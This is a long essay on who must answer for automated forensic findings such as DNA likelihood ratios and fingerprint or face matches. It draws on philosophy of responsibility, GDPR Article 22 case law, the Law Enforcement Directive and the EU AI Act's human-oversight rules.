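A forensic finding usually goes further than a reading. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 on a screen is a reading. To say that the DNA on the pistol supports the suspect's inclusion is also to say that the right samples went into the program, that the settings suited them and that the ratio bears on this man. Whoever issues the report asserts all of this. If software drafts the sentence and the laboratory sends it to the prosecutor unread, the laboratory has still presented it as its own finding. The premise therefore holds for reports but not for readings. To cover readings, the argument needs the further principle that the state should not use a reading against anybody until someone is prepared to assert what it means. That seems right, since a number proves nothing about the suspect if nobody can say which samples produced it.

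Work in the philosophy of testimony supports the idea that asserting something involves an undertaking. Richard Moran holds that a person who tells you something does more than give you evidence, because the speaker also offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. A photograph is evidence of what it shows, whatever the person who produced it intends. A forensic certificate can contain both this kind of evidence and a personal assurance. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, a drug case that the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, the prosecution relied on a chemist's sworn certificate. *Beyond Cross-Examination* treats the certificate as a machine's result combined with the chemist's personal assurance that the machine was properly calibrated, cleaned and maintained.

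An analyst's sincere assurance can still be worthless, though, and a jury learns more from a laboratory's error rate than from an analyst's confidence. Moran's account explains that the accused may demand that the analyst defend the statement, but it does not show that the statement is more likely to be true because someone vouches for it.

The part about bearing the consequences is too strong, since a person can be answerable without being liable. The philosopher Antony Duff builds his theory of criminal law on this difference. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), he imagines that you come home to find that he has driven into your parked car. You can expect an explanation from him before you know whether he was at fault. He escapes blame if he explains that he swerved to avoid a child or that his well-maintained steering suddenly failed, but you may still blame him if he explains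 that he swerved to avoid a snail. To deny responsibility altogether, he would have to claim, for example, that somebody else was driving.

An analyst who blames an undetectable software fault is like a driver whose steering failed. The fault may excuse the analyst, but the analyst still owes the accused an explanation. Duff uses this distinction between explaining something and being to blame for it to separate criminal offenses from defenses. That use is controversial, and *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* (2012) rejects it as both a false description of the law and an unappealing ideal. The argument about forensic analysts relies only on the everyday distinction. In *Answering for Crime*, Duff (2007) also stresses that people answer to those with the standing to call them to account. For a forensic finding, that plainly includes the accused and the court, so an analyst who has satisfied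 only a supervisor has not yet answered to either.

### Could software answer for itself?

The claim that software cannot defend a statement is weaker than it was when Pasquale wrote. A language model can produce reasons for a result and reply to questions about them. A DNA program can rerun its calculation assuming four contributors instead of three. The language model's reasons may not match how the DNA program reached its result, but human experts also rationalize.

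A program would not itself bear the consequences of its statements. If a court ordered a program deleted, it would be punishing the owner, and any compensation would come from the owner or an insurer. *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (Balkin, 2016) uses the term "homunculus fallacy" for attributing human intention and agency to machines. Talking about holding a program responsible encourages that mistake and may benefit the program's owner.

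Philosophers disagree about whether giving reasons can be separated from the rest of responsibility. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that there are three distinct conceptions of responsibility. Roughly, an act is attributable to people when it expresses their character, they are answerable when others can ask for their reasons, and they are accountable when others can make a demand of them and resent their failure to meet it. This last conception is a moral one, narrower than accountability to a court or regulator. According to Shoemaker's profile at Tulane University, the three types depend on different capacities. If so, a machine might one day have the capacity for one type but not the others. In reply, Smith (2012) defends a unified account of responsibility, which leaves less room for a machine to be responsible in only one of these ways.

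The premise that software cannot answer for a statement is therefore strongest when it means that software cannot bear consequences. If programs become good at explaining their results truthfully, the case for requiring a human will depend on the need to hold someone accountable, and a laboratory or company might serve that purpose just as well as an individual.

### "The DNA supports inclusion"

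Suppose the report on the pistol reads "the DNA supports inclusion". To include someone, in DNA work, is to treat them as a possible contributor to the sample. The phrase leaves out how strong the support is and what the alternative was. Whoever answers for it should at least be able to restate it as a likelihood ratio, with both hypotheses spelled out. Four people or bodies might be asked to defend it:

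| Who answers | Can defend | Cannot defend from their own knowledge | Can put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Which peaks are real, the number of contributors, the hypotheses, the wording | The program's code | This report |
| Laboratory director | The choice of program, the tests of it and the limits on its use | The judgments made on this sample | Laboratory procedures and earlier cases |
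| Developer | The statistical model and the code | Whether the laboratory used them properly here | Faults in the program |
| Vendor | What it told customers about tests, limits and known faults | The evidence in this case | Its warnings, contracts and refusals to disclose |

The analyst is the natural person to answer first, because the choices specific to a case are usually the analyst's, and those choices can decide the result. *Beyond Cross-Examination* cites *Roberts v. United States*, a 2007 appeal in which an analyst had overridden the FBI's default threshold for stutter, the small false peaks that DNA copying produces beside real ones. Whether Roberts was the source of the DNA in a rape kit depended on that decision. A developer could not have defended it, because it was not part of the program.

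The director answers for the laboratory's decision to use this program on mixtures this weak, which the analyst did not make. A director who also signs the report may take on a further responsibility. Duff (2021), in *Taking Criminal Responsibility*, considers whether people can create new responsibilities for themselves by taking responsibility. Signing plausibly does this, since a director with no earlier part in the case now has to explain why the report went out, but it cannot give the director any knowledge of the peaks.

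The developer has probably never heard of the suspect, and vouches only for the general claim that the program computes ratios correctly from data of a certain kind. But if a coding error produced the ratio, the analyst's honest answers will not help, because only the developer can explain what went wrong. The vendor, which may be the same company, can try to use its contract to avoid having to answer, as DoNotPay did. A laboratory can refuse those terms and buy the program only if the vendor agrees to supply test results, report faults and send someone who can answer questions about the program. Pasquale's disclosure rule would then give the defense the name of someone who has a duty to answer.

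None of the four can defend the whole sentence. Requiring a named person to answer for it makes sense if that person answers first and the others must address what that person cannot. If only the analyst has any duty, the analyst risks becoming a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

### When nobody is to blame

Duff notes that philosophers often make blame depend on control and knowledge. Automation can cause harm that nobody controlled or could have foreseen, leaving what writers on the subject call a responsibility gap. For example, a coding fault could inflate the ratio for the pistol and put the suspect in prison for a year, even though the developer followed good practice, the laboratory tested the program thoroughly and the analyst made no mistake. Blaming any of them would be unfair, but it seems wrong that the suspect should have nobody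 to turn to.

Duff distinguishes having to answer for harm from being liable for it. He points out that in ordinary life, people must answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident. Some British criminal statutes work similarly. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, the prosecution need only prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, and the shopkeeper can then avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Duff describes this as strict answerability without strict liability.

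A regulator could treat laboratories the same way. Once someone showed that a finding was wrong, the laboratory would have to explain it and prove that its precautions were reasonable, and the prisoner would not have to find the fault in the code. Critics' objection that such rules conflict with the presumption of innocence is weaker for a laboratory facing its regulator than for a person facing conviction. The prisoner may also need compensation, which a legislature can provide without deciding that anyone was at fault.

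The gap in accountability is harder to close when nobody can explain the result. The developers of a neural network may be unable to say why it gave two faces a high similarity score. Naming one of them helps little, because that person can report only how the program performed on faces of known identity. A court can ask for an explanation before the jury sees the evidence and exclude the result if the explanation is inadequate, whereas people discover such a gap in a road accident only after the harm has happened.

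### Vouching for what one cannot check

The table's third column raises the objection that a named person's undertaking may be a pretense if no one understands the whole system. *Beyond Cross-Examination* uses the term "distributed cognition" for thinking spread over several people and tools, and gives DNA reports as an example. To be responsible for something, a person must also meet what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls epistemic conditions, which concern what the person must know or believe. An analyst who cannot read the code does not seem to meet these conditions for a claim that the code is correct.

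However, experts have always relied on things they did not check. Federal Rule of Evidence 703 lets them base opinions on material that would not itself be admissible. *Beyond Cross-Examination* observes that without this rule, an opponent might insist on questioning everyone the expert had learned from, including a graduate adviser. Reliance is reasonable when the expert has good grounds for it and can state them. For example, an analyst might say, "I have not examined the code, but we tested the program on three-person mixtures as weak as this one, and here are the errors." A lawyer can probe that claim, and the analyst can defend it more easily than a claim that the program is correct.

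The objection succeeds when the signer has no grounds for the statement. After the 2008 financial crisis, American homeowners faced foreclosure based on affidavits from "robo-signers", back-office staff who signed quickly without doing the checks that the affidavits described. Pasquale mentions the practice as a fraud. Since a person signed every affidavit, the practice also shows why his demand for a responsible person must require more than a name. A laboratory report signed in the same way would misstate what the signer had done, even if the DNA result were right.

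### Person or institution

An institution might be better able to answer for a statement than any individual. *Holding others responsible* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who describes responsibility as a relation in which "an individual (or group)" is responsible to others for something, and Pasquale's disclosure rule also accepts an entity. A laboratory usually outlasts its analysts and has money or insurance. It can also suspend a program and reopen every case in which the program was used, which an analyst who moved to another job three years ago cannot do.

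An institution can answer questions only through people, and it can choose a spokesperson who knows little. Its managers can keep referring the defense's questions to other departments until the defense runs out of time. A named analyst who has sworn to a statement is harder to replace with a more convenient witness. The threat of personal disgrace may also make the analyst more careful, or only more defensive about an error.

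The fact that software cannot answer for a statement therefore does not by itself show that a named person must. At least for now, a person who knows the case should give the accused reasons for the statement, while the institution should pay compensation and correct past cases. Requiring only an analyst's signature does not ensure compensation or correction, and it ensures that the accused can get reasons only when the analyst has them.

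### Testing the process instead of the witness

The most radical objection is that courts should stop looking for a person when a standardized process produced the evidence. Cheng and Nunn (2019) illustrate this in *Beyond the Witness* with a chair that collapses. If a craftsman made it, it makes sense to question him about his choices. If it came from a factory, the individual line worker matters little, and the useful evidence is the design, the quality checks and the company's procedures. They argue that evidence law still treats evidence from standardized processes as if a craftsman had produced it.

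Cheng and Nunn's test is whether the value of the evidence depends on a particular individual's qualities or on a general process. When an examiner compares two hairs under a microscope and declares a match, the evidence depends on the examiner, who should testify. In other cases, an analyst sequences mitochondrial DNA from a hair without knowing who the suspect is, and a computer declares the match using cutoffs fixed in advance. Cheng and Nunn consider the process the real accuser here and would not require the analyst to testify.

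They think the accused loses little by giving up cross-examination of the analyst. An analyst who handles many samples is unlikely to remember the one at issue, may not understand how the machine works, and spends a day in court that could have gone to casework. In place of cross-examination, the defense would get enhanced discovery, which is much wider pretrial access to the process behind the evidence. It could see calibration records and operating procedures, test the machine on known samples, or send the laboratory disguised samples to check its accuracy. Jurors would judge the process by whether it had been tested, how open it was to outside criticism, and whether it followed objective standards.

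This could be a large improvement for the accused. Testing a program on a hundred known samples may begin to reveal its false positive rate, which a day of questioning an analyst will not. The change would also reward laboratories that test themselves and publish the results. But Cheng and Nunn would allow exceptions, such as machines certified by a government agency, and a defendant whose case fell under one might get neither a witness nor access.

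*Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to Cheng and Nunn, supports the new tools but rejects the division between persons and processes. Hair examiners follow training and protocols, and DNA analysts depart from protocols when a sample seems to require it, as in *Roberts*. The reply argues that courts should ask what information the jury needs to assess a piece of evidence, whatever its source. Error rates would be as useful for the hair examiner as for the machine. The chemist's assurance in *Melendez-Diaz* would still need scrutiny, but maintenance and contamination logs might be a better test of it than questioning someone who has forgotten the day of the analysis.

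The reply is more convincing on this point, at least for DNA mixtures. Cheng and Nunn describe DNA typing as a process that leaves the technician little to decide. That description fits a clean sample from one person far better than it fits the swab from the pistol. Their proposal works best where analysts make no choices, and a laboratory could show this only by disclosing every time its analysts overrode the defaults.

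Tests of a process help a jury decide how far to believe a result, but they do not determine who must give the accused reasons for using it, which is Pasquale's question. Cheng and Nunn acknowledge some of this, wondering whether their approach would weaken the moral force of judicial pronouncements and favor efficiency across the system over individualized justice, which Binns reserves for human judgment.

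If the process were fully tested and documented, a named person would have less to defend, and it might be possible to confirm from the logs that this sample went through the usual steps. Whoever made the case-specific choices would still need to defend them. Someone would also have to remain responsible for the statement after the trial. If the developer finds a fault two years later, a man convicted partly on the ratio in the old report may never hear of the fault unless someone has a duty to withdraw the statement and tell him.

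## Finding the step that counts as the decision

Nobody can be held accountable for a decision until it is clear which step counts as the decision. In the face search from the shop camera, a program ranks the faces, an examiner picks one, a detective makes an arrest and a prosecutor brings a charge. A rule that a person must make "the decision" could refer to any of these steps. European courts and scholars have faced the same problem in disputes about credit, welfare and air travel, and much of their reasoning also applies to forensic results.

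### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A separate EU directive governs most police work, so Article 22 is more useful to a police laboratory for its concepts than for the duties it imposes. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the article remains in force in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D.

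*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which covered judicial, administrative and private decisions. An early dispute about the EU's 1995 version arose in a criminal case in which a computer had compared a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. In 1998, France's supreme court held that the rule did not apply because the comparison did not profile the defendant's personality. That reason would be weaker today because Article 22 of the GDPR can apply without profiling.

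In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, start from legal scholar Lee Bygrave's view that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting a particular attitude or stance toward them. Bygrave distinguishes this from preparing or supporting a decision. On this view, identifying someone as the man in the picture is a decision, while converting the picture into a template only prepares for one. A ranked list of faces falls between the two. The wording of the GDPR's preamble is looser and allows a decision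 to include a "measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Under guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, a decision is solely automated if no human has meaningful involvement in it. Review by someone without the authority or competence to change the output does not count as meaningful involvement. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that courts and regulators had begun to examine reporting lines and staff training to see whether a reviewer had any real influence, although courts had often accepted quite limited involvement as enough.

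An arrest clearly has legal effects, but a lead is harder to classify. SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, produced risk reports on individuals, and campaigners argued that submitting such a report was an automated decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the report had no legal effect but did affect people significantly. It did not rule on whether the report met the full definition of an automated decision, but it considered the effect when assessing whether the legislation violated the right to private life. A face match that prompts detectives to watch a man's home is similar, since he may have good reason to object even if he loses no legal right.

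Article 22 permits solely automated decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the decision may not use genetic data or identifying biometric data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This restriction would cover DNA profiles, fingerprints and face templates. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, so an organization has to work out in advance which of its steps the article covers.

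### Five complications

Finding the step that counts as the decision is difficult when a process has several stages, as Reuben Binns and the technology law scholar Michael Veale show in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They use stylized examples based on real systems to identify five complications for Article 22. They write about data protection in general, but each complication also has a counterpart in forensic work.

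A process can include plenty of human input overall but none in some people's cases. Suppose a laboratory's program automatically reports results for samples that contain only one person's DNA and sends mixtures to an analyst. If a man's case involves a sample of the first kind, no analyst reviews his result. Whether the decision was solely automated then depends on whether one considers the laboratory's whole process or only his case. It seems right to consider only his case, because the analysts' work on mixtures had no effect on his result.

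It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. Palmiotto's *When is a decision automated?* describes a British tool that sorted visa applications into streams. The Home Office said that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. It stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it. A laboratory might make the same defense of a program that sends some fingerprints to examiners and others to a low-priority queue. If nobody ever opens the queue, putting a print there amounts to refusing to examine it.

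Davis and Schwemer would solve this by reading "decision" broadly, to include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone. Otherwise, they argue, an organization could avoid the law by adding a person whose involvement made no difference. They acknowledge the objection that a broad reading gives the word "solely" no effect, since legislators presumably chose it to exclude processes in which a human takes part. This is a good objection to treating every intermediate output as a decision, but it is weaker where an automated output settles the result, because that step was solely automated.

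It is also unclear whether potential effects count or only those that happen. A face search may compare the shop camera's image with a million people. Any of them could appear on the candidate list, but perhaps 20 do, and the police arrest one. Counting potential effects would mean the police need safeguards for everyone in the database before they run the search. If only actual effects count, the rule protects the man they arrest, but nobody can identify him until the search is over. *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, gives a similar example, in which a ban from an online service is trivial for one user and costs another money. Counting potential effects makes more sense for a prohibition that organizations must obey in advance. But almost any police search could harm someone, so this reading might cover nearly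 all of them.

An early automated step can also rule out outcomes that a later reviewer would have chosen. Suppose software selects 300 of the 60,000 messages on a seized phone for a detective to read, and leaves out the one that supports the suspect's alibi. The detective may read all 300 carefully and have full authority to drop the case, but cannot act on a message the software left out. A fingerprint examiner has the same problem when an automated search fails to return the right person.

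Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from the importance of earlier ones, even when those steps exclude no options. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, calls this perhaps the most significant of the five. She points out that earlier automated decisions change the "choice architecture", the way the options appear to whoever makes the final choice. An examiner who sees one face at the top of the screen with a score of 98 has a different task from one who sees 20 faces in random order, partly because of automation bias. A regulator who inspects only the examiner's signed form won't learn who designed the screen.

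Based on the article, Hildebrandt also warns legislators that laws written only for AI systems that learn from data will miss programs that follow fixed rules. A rule that discards every fingerprint with fewer than eight minutiae needs only one line of code, but it may end more inquiries than a neural network does.

Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will find it hard to produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems.

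### Ten thousand marks

An invented laboratory shows how several of these complications can occur together. In one year it receives 10,000 finger marks from crime scenes. Software sorts them as follows:

| What the software does | Marks | Share of all marks | Marks an examiner reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards the mark | 8,000 | 80% | 0 |
| Reports a match to the police | 500 | 5% | 0 |
| Sends the mark to an examiner | 1,500 | 15% | 1,500 |

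Assume that each of the 500 reports names a different person. The laboratory's review rate is the average of the three groups' rates, weighted by their size:

(0.80 × 0%) + (0.05 × 0%) + (0.15 × 100%) = 15%

The director could leave out the discarded marks and announce that examiners reviewed 1,500 of the remaining 2,000, or 75%. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the review rate for the 500 people named by the software is zero. Extra staff would not necessarily help these people. If examiners also reviewed all 8,000 discarded marks, the overall rate would rise to 95%, but still nobody would have checked a single automatic match. If a group makes up a share *s* of the cases, the overall review rate can be as high as 1 − *s* even when nobody reviews any case in that group. The rate is therefore least informative about small groups, and people whom software names without review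 may well be a small group.

The laboratory might argue that the 500 are the clearest matches and that examiners' time is better spent on difficult marks, and it could be right. But if even 1% of the automatic matches are wrong, the software has named the wrong person five times, and reviewing the other 1,500 marks will not find those errors. The police may also not know which results to treat with caution. If examiners confirm 300 matches among their 1,500 marks, detectives receive 800 names and cannot tell which 300 an examiner has checked unless the reports identify them.

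The 8,000 discarded marks may include some left by offenders whom the police never find, and some that would help a suspect. Suppose the software matches a man to a clear print on a shop's door, which any customer could have touched, and discards a smudged print from inside the till. If somebody else left the print in the till, it could help the man's defence. Article 22 fits this situation badly because the discard identifies nobody, so it is hard to describe as a decision about him, although it may affect him as much as the match does.

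Examiners could estimate how many usable marks the software discards by checking a random sample of the discards. If they find 8 usable marks in a sample of 400, or 2%, the full 8,000 probably contain about 160. If they find none, the full set may still contain some. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, which would be 60 marks.

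### A score that is itself the decision

The judgment that set out the three conditions concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

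The CJEU disagreed. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loan applications from consumers with low scores. The score therefore played "a determining role", and producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally would not have the information that SCHUFA held.

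Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically and one piece of information at a bank that does not. The Hamburg data protection commissioner quickly compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

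For a forensic score, the equivalent evidence is what police and prosecutors do next. If detectives arrest the top candidate after almost every face search without looking for other evidence, the search has in effect decided the arrest, even if the printout is labeled an investigative lead. If they arrest only after finding independent evidence, the search was a lead. A laboratory or vendor cannot tell which happened from its own records, so a drafter who wants to apply the test must also require the police to record what they did with each result.

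Detectives' responses to the program's errors are better evidence of whether they are deferring to its score than their overall rate of agreement. If the program is right 98% of the time, a detective who checks every result carefully will still agree with it in about 98% of cases, so a high rate of agreement is not enough to show deference.

The judgment also does not settle how heavily someone must rely on a score before it becomes a decision, since reliance in "almost all cases" was an easy example. The court said little about people who help produce the score, because the question put to it already described the scoring as automated. An analyst chooses the number of contributors for a DNA likelihood ratio, so the ratio may not be solely automated even if the prosecutor follows it without question. The 500 automatic fingerprint matches are much more like SCHUFA's scores.

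### Reviewing every match

The CJEU's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerns a system closer to forensic searching. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The software had produced a "fairly substantial" number of false positives, and the court reasoned that the system's suitability essentially depended on people checking the results properly.

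Staff at the unit must therefore review each positive match individually before passing it to the police or another authority. They must withhold it if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. Each country must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. An authority may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that significantly affects someone. It must consider the human reviewer's conclusion and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review.

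Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* suggests that this amounts to a duty to notify people about positive matches. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and the passenger must be able to as well unless state security is at risk.

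If the same standard applied to the invented laboratory, the 500 unreviewed matches would breach it. Reviewing 75% of matches would be no defense because the standard requires a review of each one. It also requires that review to happen before the name leaves the unit. A fingerprint laboratory could adopt these requirements almost unchanged.

However, the court was interpreting a directive about air passengers that already required human review. Its reasoning about false positives would apply to any search that produces many of them, but the ruling does not automatically impose the same duty on searches of a fingerprint or face database. The ruling also covers only positive matches, so nobody has to recheck the passengers whom the software passed over. Discarded crime-scene marks are different because one of them may clear a suspect. Copying the passenger rule would protect the 500 people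 named but leave the 8,000 discarded marks unexamined.

### Explaining an automated result

Once a step counts as an automated decision, the person affected can ask for an explanation of it. The CJEU considered this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

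After an Austrian court ordered a proper explanation, another court in Vienna had to decide how to enforce the order. It appointed an expert, who recommended giving CK her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The expert also recommended giving her a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

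The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake.

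A forensic laboratory could give this kind of explanation for the DNA on the pistol by telling the suspect, for example, that the likelihood ratio was 10,000 assuming three contributors but would have been 40 assuming four. He would then know which assumption to challenge. This goes slightly further than the judgment, which refers to changes in personal data, because the number of contributors is an assumption about the sample. The word "actually" would also rule out a language model's plausible but inaccurate account of the calculation.

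An explanation that a suspect can understand will usually be too brief for his expert, who may need the formula or code that the court considered unhelpful to CK. The ruling sets a minimum for what the person affected must be told, but it does not settle what the defense should receive in a criminal trial.

The right to an explanation also depends on the decision being automated in the Article 22 sense. The GDPR requires this information "at least" for such decisions, so it is unclear whether other decisions require it too. If a laboratory adds a reviewer with real authority, the result may no longer be solely automated, and the suspect may lose this right. A drafter can avoid this by requiring an explanation of any automated result that contributed to the decision, whether or not a person reviewed it.

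### Locating the step that needs a person

A drafter can find this step by following individual items through the whole process and asking:

1. What can happen to an item, and how many items does each outcome affect? The people named need a separate count, as the 500 did.
2. Which output first names someone or removes something from view? In the invented laboratory, these are the match report and the discard.
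3. What do the recipients do with the output, and what do they do when it is wrong? If they simply act on it, the output is in practice the decision.
4. Can the next person see enough to reach a different conclusion? A detective who receives a name without the mark cannot redo the comparison.
5. Which consequence would be hard to reverse? A reviewer can correct a file later but cannot undo a night in a cell, so the review has to come before the arrest.
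6. Who set the rule that sorts the items, and who can change it? A person may be needed there even if nobody could feasibly review every item.
7. What could the affected person learn about the automated step, and from whom?

In the hypothetical laboratory, an examiner should check each of the 500 matches before the police receive a name. The laboratory probably lacks the time to review all 8,000 discards, so someone with the authority to change the discard rule should regularly sample the marks it rejects and be able to retrieve one when the defense asks for it.

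## Checking which rules require human review

After identifying the step that needs human review, a drafter has to check whether a law or standard already requires it. As of December 2026, the requirements vary widely by jurisdiction. The EU's most detailed rules do not apply yet, the United Kingdom has recently loosened its rules, and American legislation deals mostly with face searches. Many laboratories' strictest requirements come from technical standards.

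### What the first laws guarded against

The French data protection law of 1978 set one rule for courts and another for administrative and private decisions. In the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that appraised someone's conduct could not rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of the same kind could not have such processing as its *sole* basis, so an official could use a profile if something else also supported the decision. Adding a human reviewer would not have allowed a court to use a profile, because the judge was already human and the law limited what the judge could rely on.

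The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them, whether or not anyone had reviewed those results.

According to a Sénat paper from the same session, legislators feared that computers might assemble scattered data into a stereotyped image that contradicted what a person was really like, and that a police state could use computers as a weapon. These fears were about files and profiles, and did not yet include the possibility that a program might misread a fingerprint.

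The stricter rule for courts is still in force. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated both rules when France revised its law, and a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale treats the ban on profile-based court decisions as current law. The ban covers processing meant to evaluate aspects of someone's personality, so it does not seem to apply to a fingerprint match or a likelihood ratio.

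The EU's 1995 data protection directive adopted only the weaker French rule. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, quotes two concerns from the European Commission, which proposed the directive. The first was that people would lose the chance to influence institutions' decisions based on their "data shadow". The second was that a computer's result looked so objective that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

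The second concern is automation bias. A rule against *solely* automated decisions is an odd remedy for it, because the person an organization adds may simply defer to the computer. Bygrave would have addressed this with much the same test as the later GDPR guidance, which is whether a person had real influence on the outcome. But he also noted that a successful objection achieved little, because the organization had to review its criteria critically but could then keep them.

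The directive gave suspects little protection. It excluded the state's criminal law activities, and a program that compares two fingerprints does not evaluate anyone's conduct or creditworthiness.

### The EU's rule for police decisions

The Law Enforcement Directive governs personal data in most police work. The EU adopted it in 2016 alongside the GDPR. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. It dropped the earlier condition that the processing evaluate personal aspects, so a fingerprint match can fall under it. The hypothetical laboratory that reported 500 matches without an examiner would have to argue either that naming someone to the police does not significantly affect them or that the police made the real decision.

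A state can authorize such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the organization responsible. Decisions based on sensitive data, including DNA and biometric identifiers, also need suitable measures to protect the person. The article forbids profiling that uses sensitive data and results in discrimination.

Article 11 sets no qualifications for the person who intervenes and does not give them the power to reverse the decision. The intervention can also come after an arrest. Because a directive takes effect through national legislation, a police laboratory has to check its own country's law, which may be stricter.

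### Which forensic systems the AI Act covers

Under Article 11, an organization can avoid the prohibition by involving a person meaningfully. But under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, a system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the resulting duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot take a system out of the category simply by requiring human involvement. The person's role can matter only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. Several programs that together influence a decision count as one system, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by selling the sorting program and the matching program separately.

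The list of high-risk uses is in the Act's Annex III. Two entries matter most for forensic work.

The first is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Searching police photographs for the face from the shop camera qualifies. The Commission's reading is that an AI search with a fingerprint from a crime scene can also qualify, because whoever left the print was not actively involved. Searching the police photographs with a picture taken in custody does not qualify, because the suspect was present and involved when it was taken. This is a strange distinction for a rule meant to prevent misidentification, although custody photographs are likely to be clearer.

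Several similar tasks fall outside this entry. Linking the print on the pistol to a print from another burglary does not identify anyone, so the Commission would not count it. Comparing the DNA on the grip with one suspect's profile is also excluded because it does not require searching a database. Some older programs may not be AI systems, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its output.

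The other entry covers AI that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. The Commission reads this narrowly, although the wording seems to cover most of the AI in a forensic laboratory. Under its reading, the entry includes software that checks whether a video is a deepfake, whether someone altered a document, or whether an informant's statements are consistent, but not software for image enhancement, crime-scene reconstruction, transcription or translation.

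It also leaves out programs that match the marks on a bullet to a database, which the Commission regards as searching and file handling. A ballistic match to the pistol could therefore help put someone on trial without the Act requiring any human oversight. The Commission reasons that the program measures similarity and that others assess reliability. This describes the software accurately, but it makes the protection depend on whether a human comparison follows, which an oversight rule would normally guarantee.

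The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft for consultation in May 2026. A laboratory should treat the examples as a strong indication of how regulators will interpret the list, but courts can interpret it differently.

### What the AI Act requires of the person

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it stands after its July 2026 revision. Article 14 mainly applies to the company that supplies the system. The supplier must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse a result. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the supplier has some room to argue that a particular tool needs less.

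Article 26 also requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A laboratory that gave the role to a trainee who could not contradict a manager would breach this duty, even if the software allowed the trainee to override its results.

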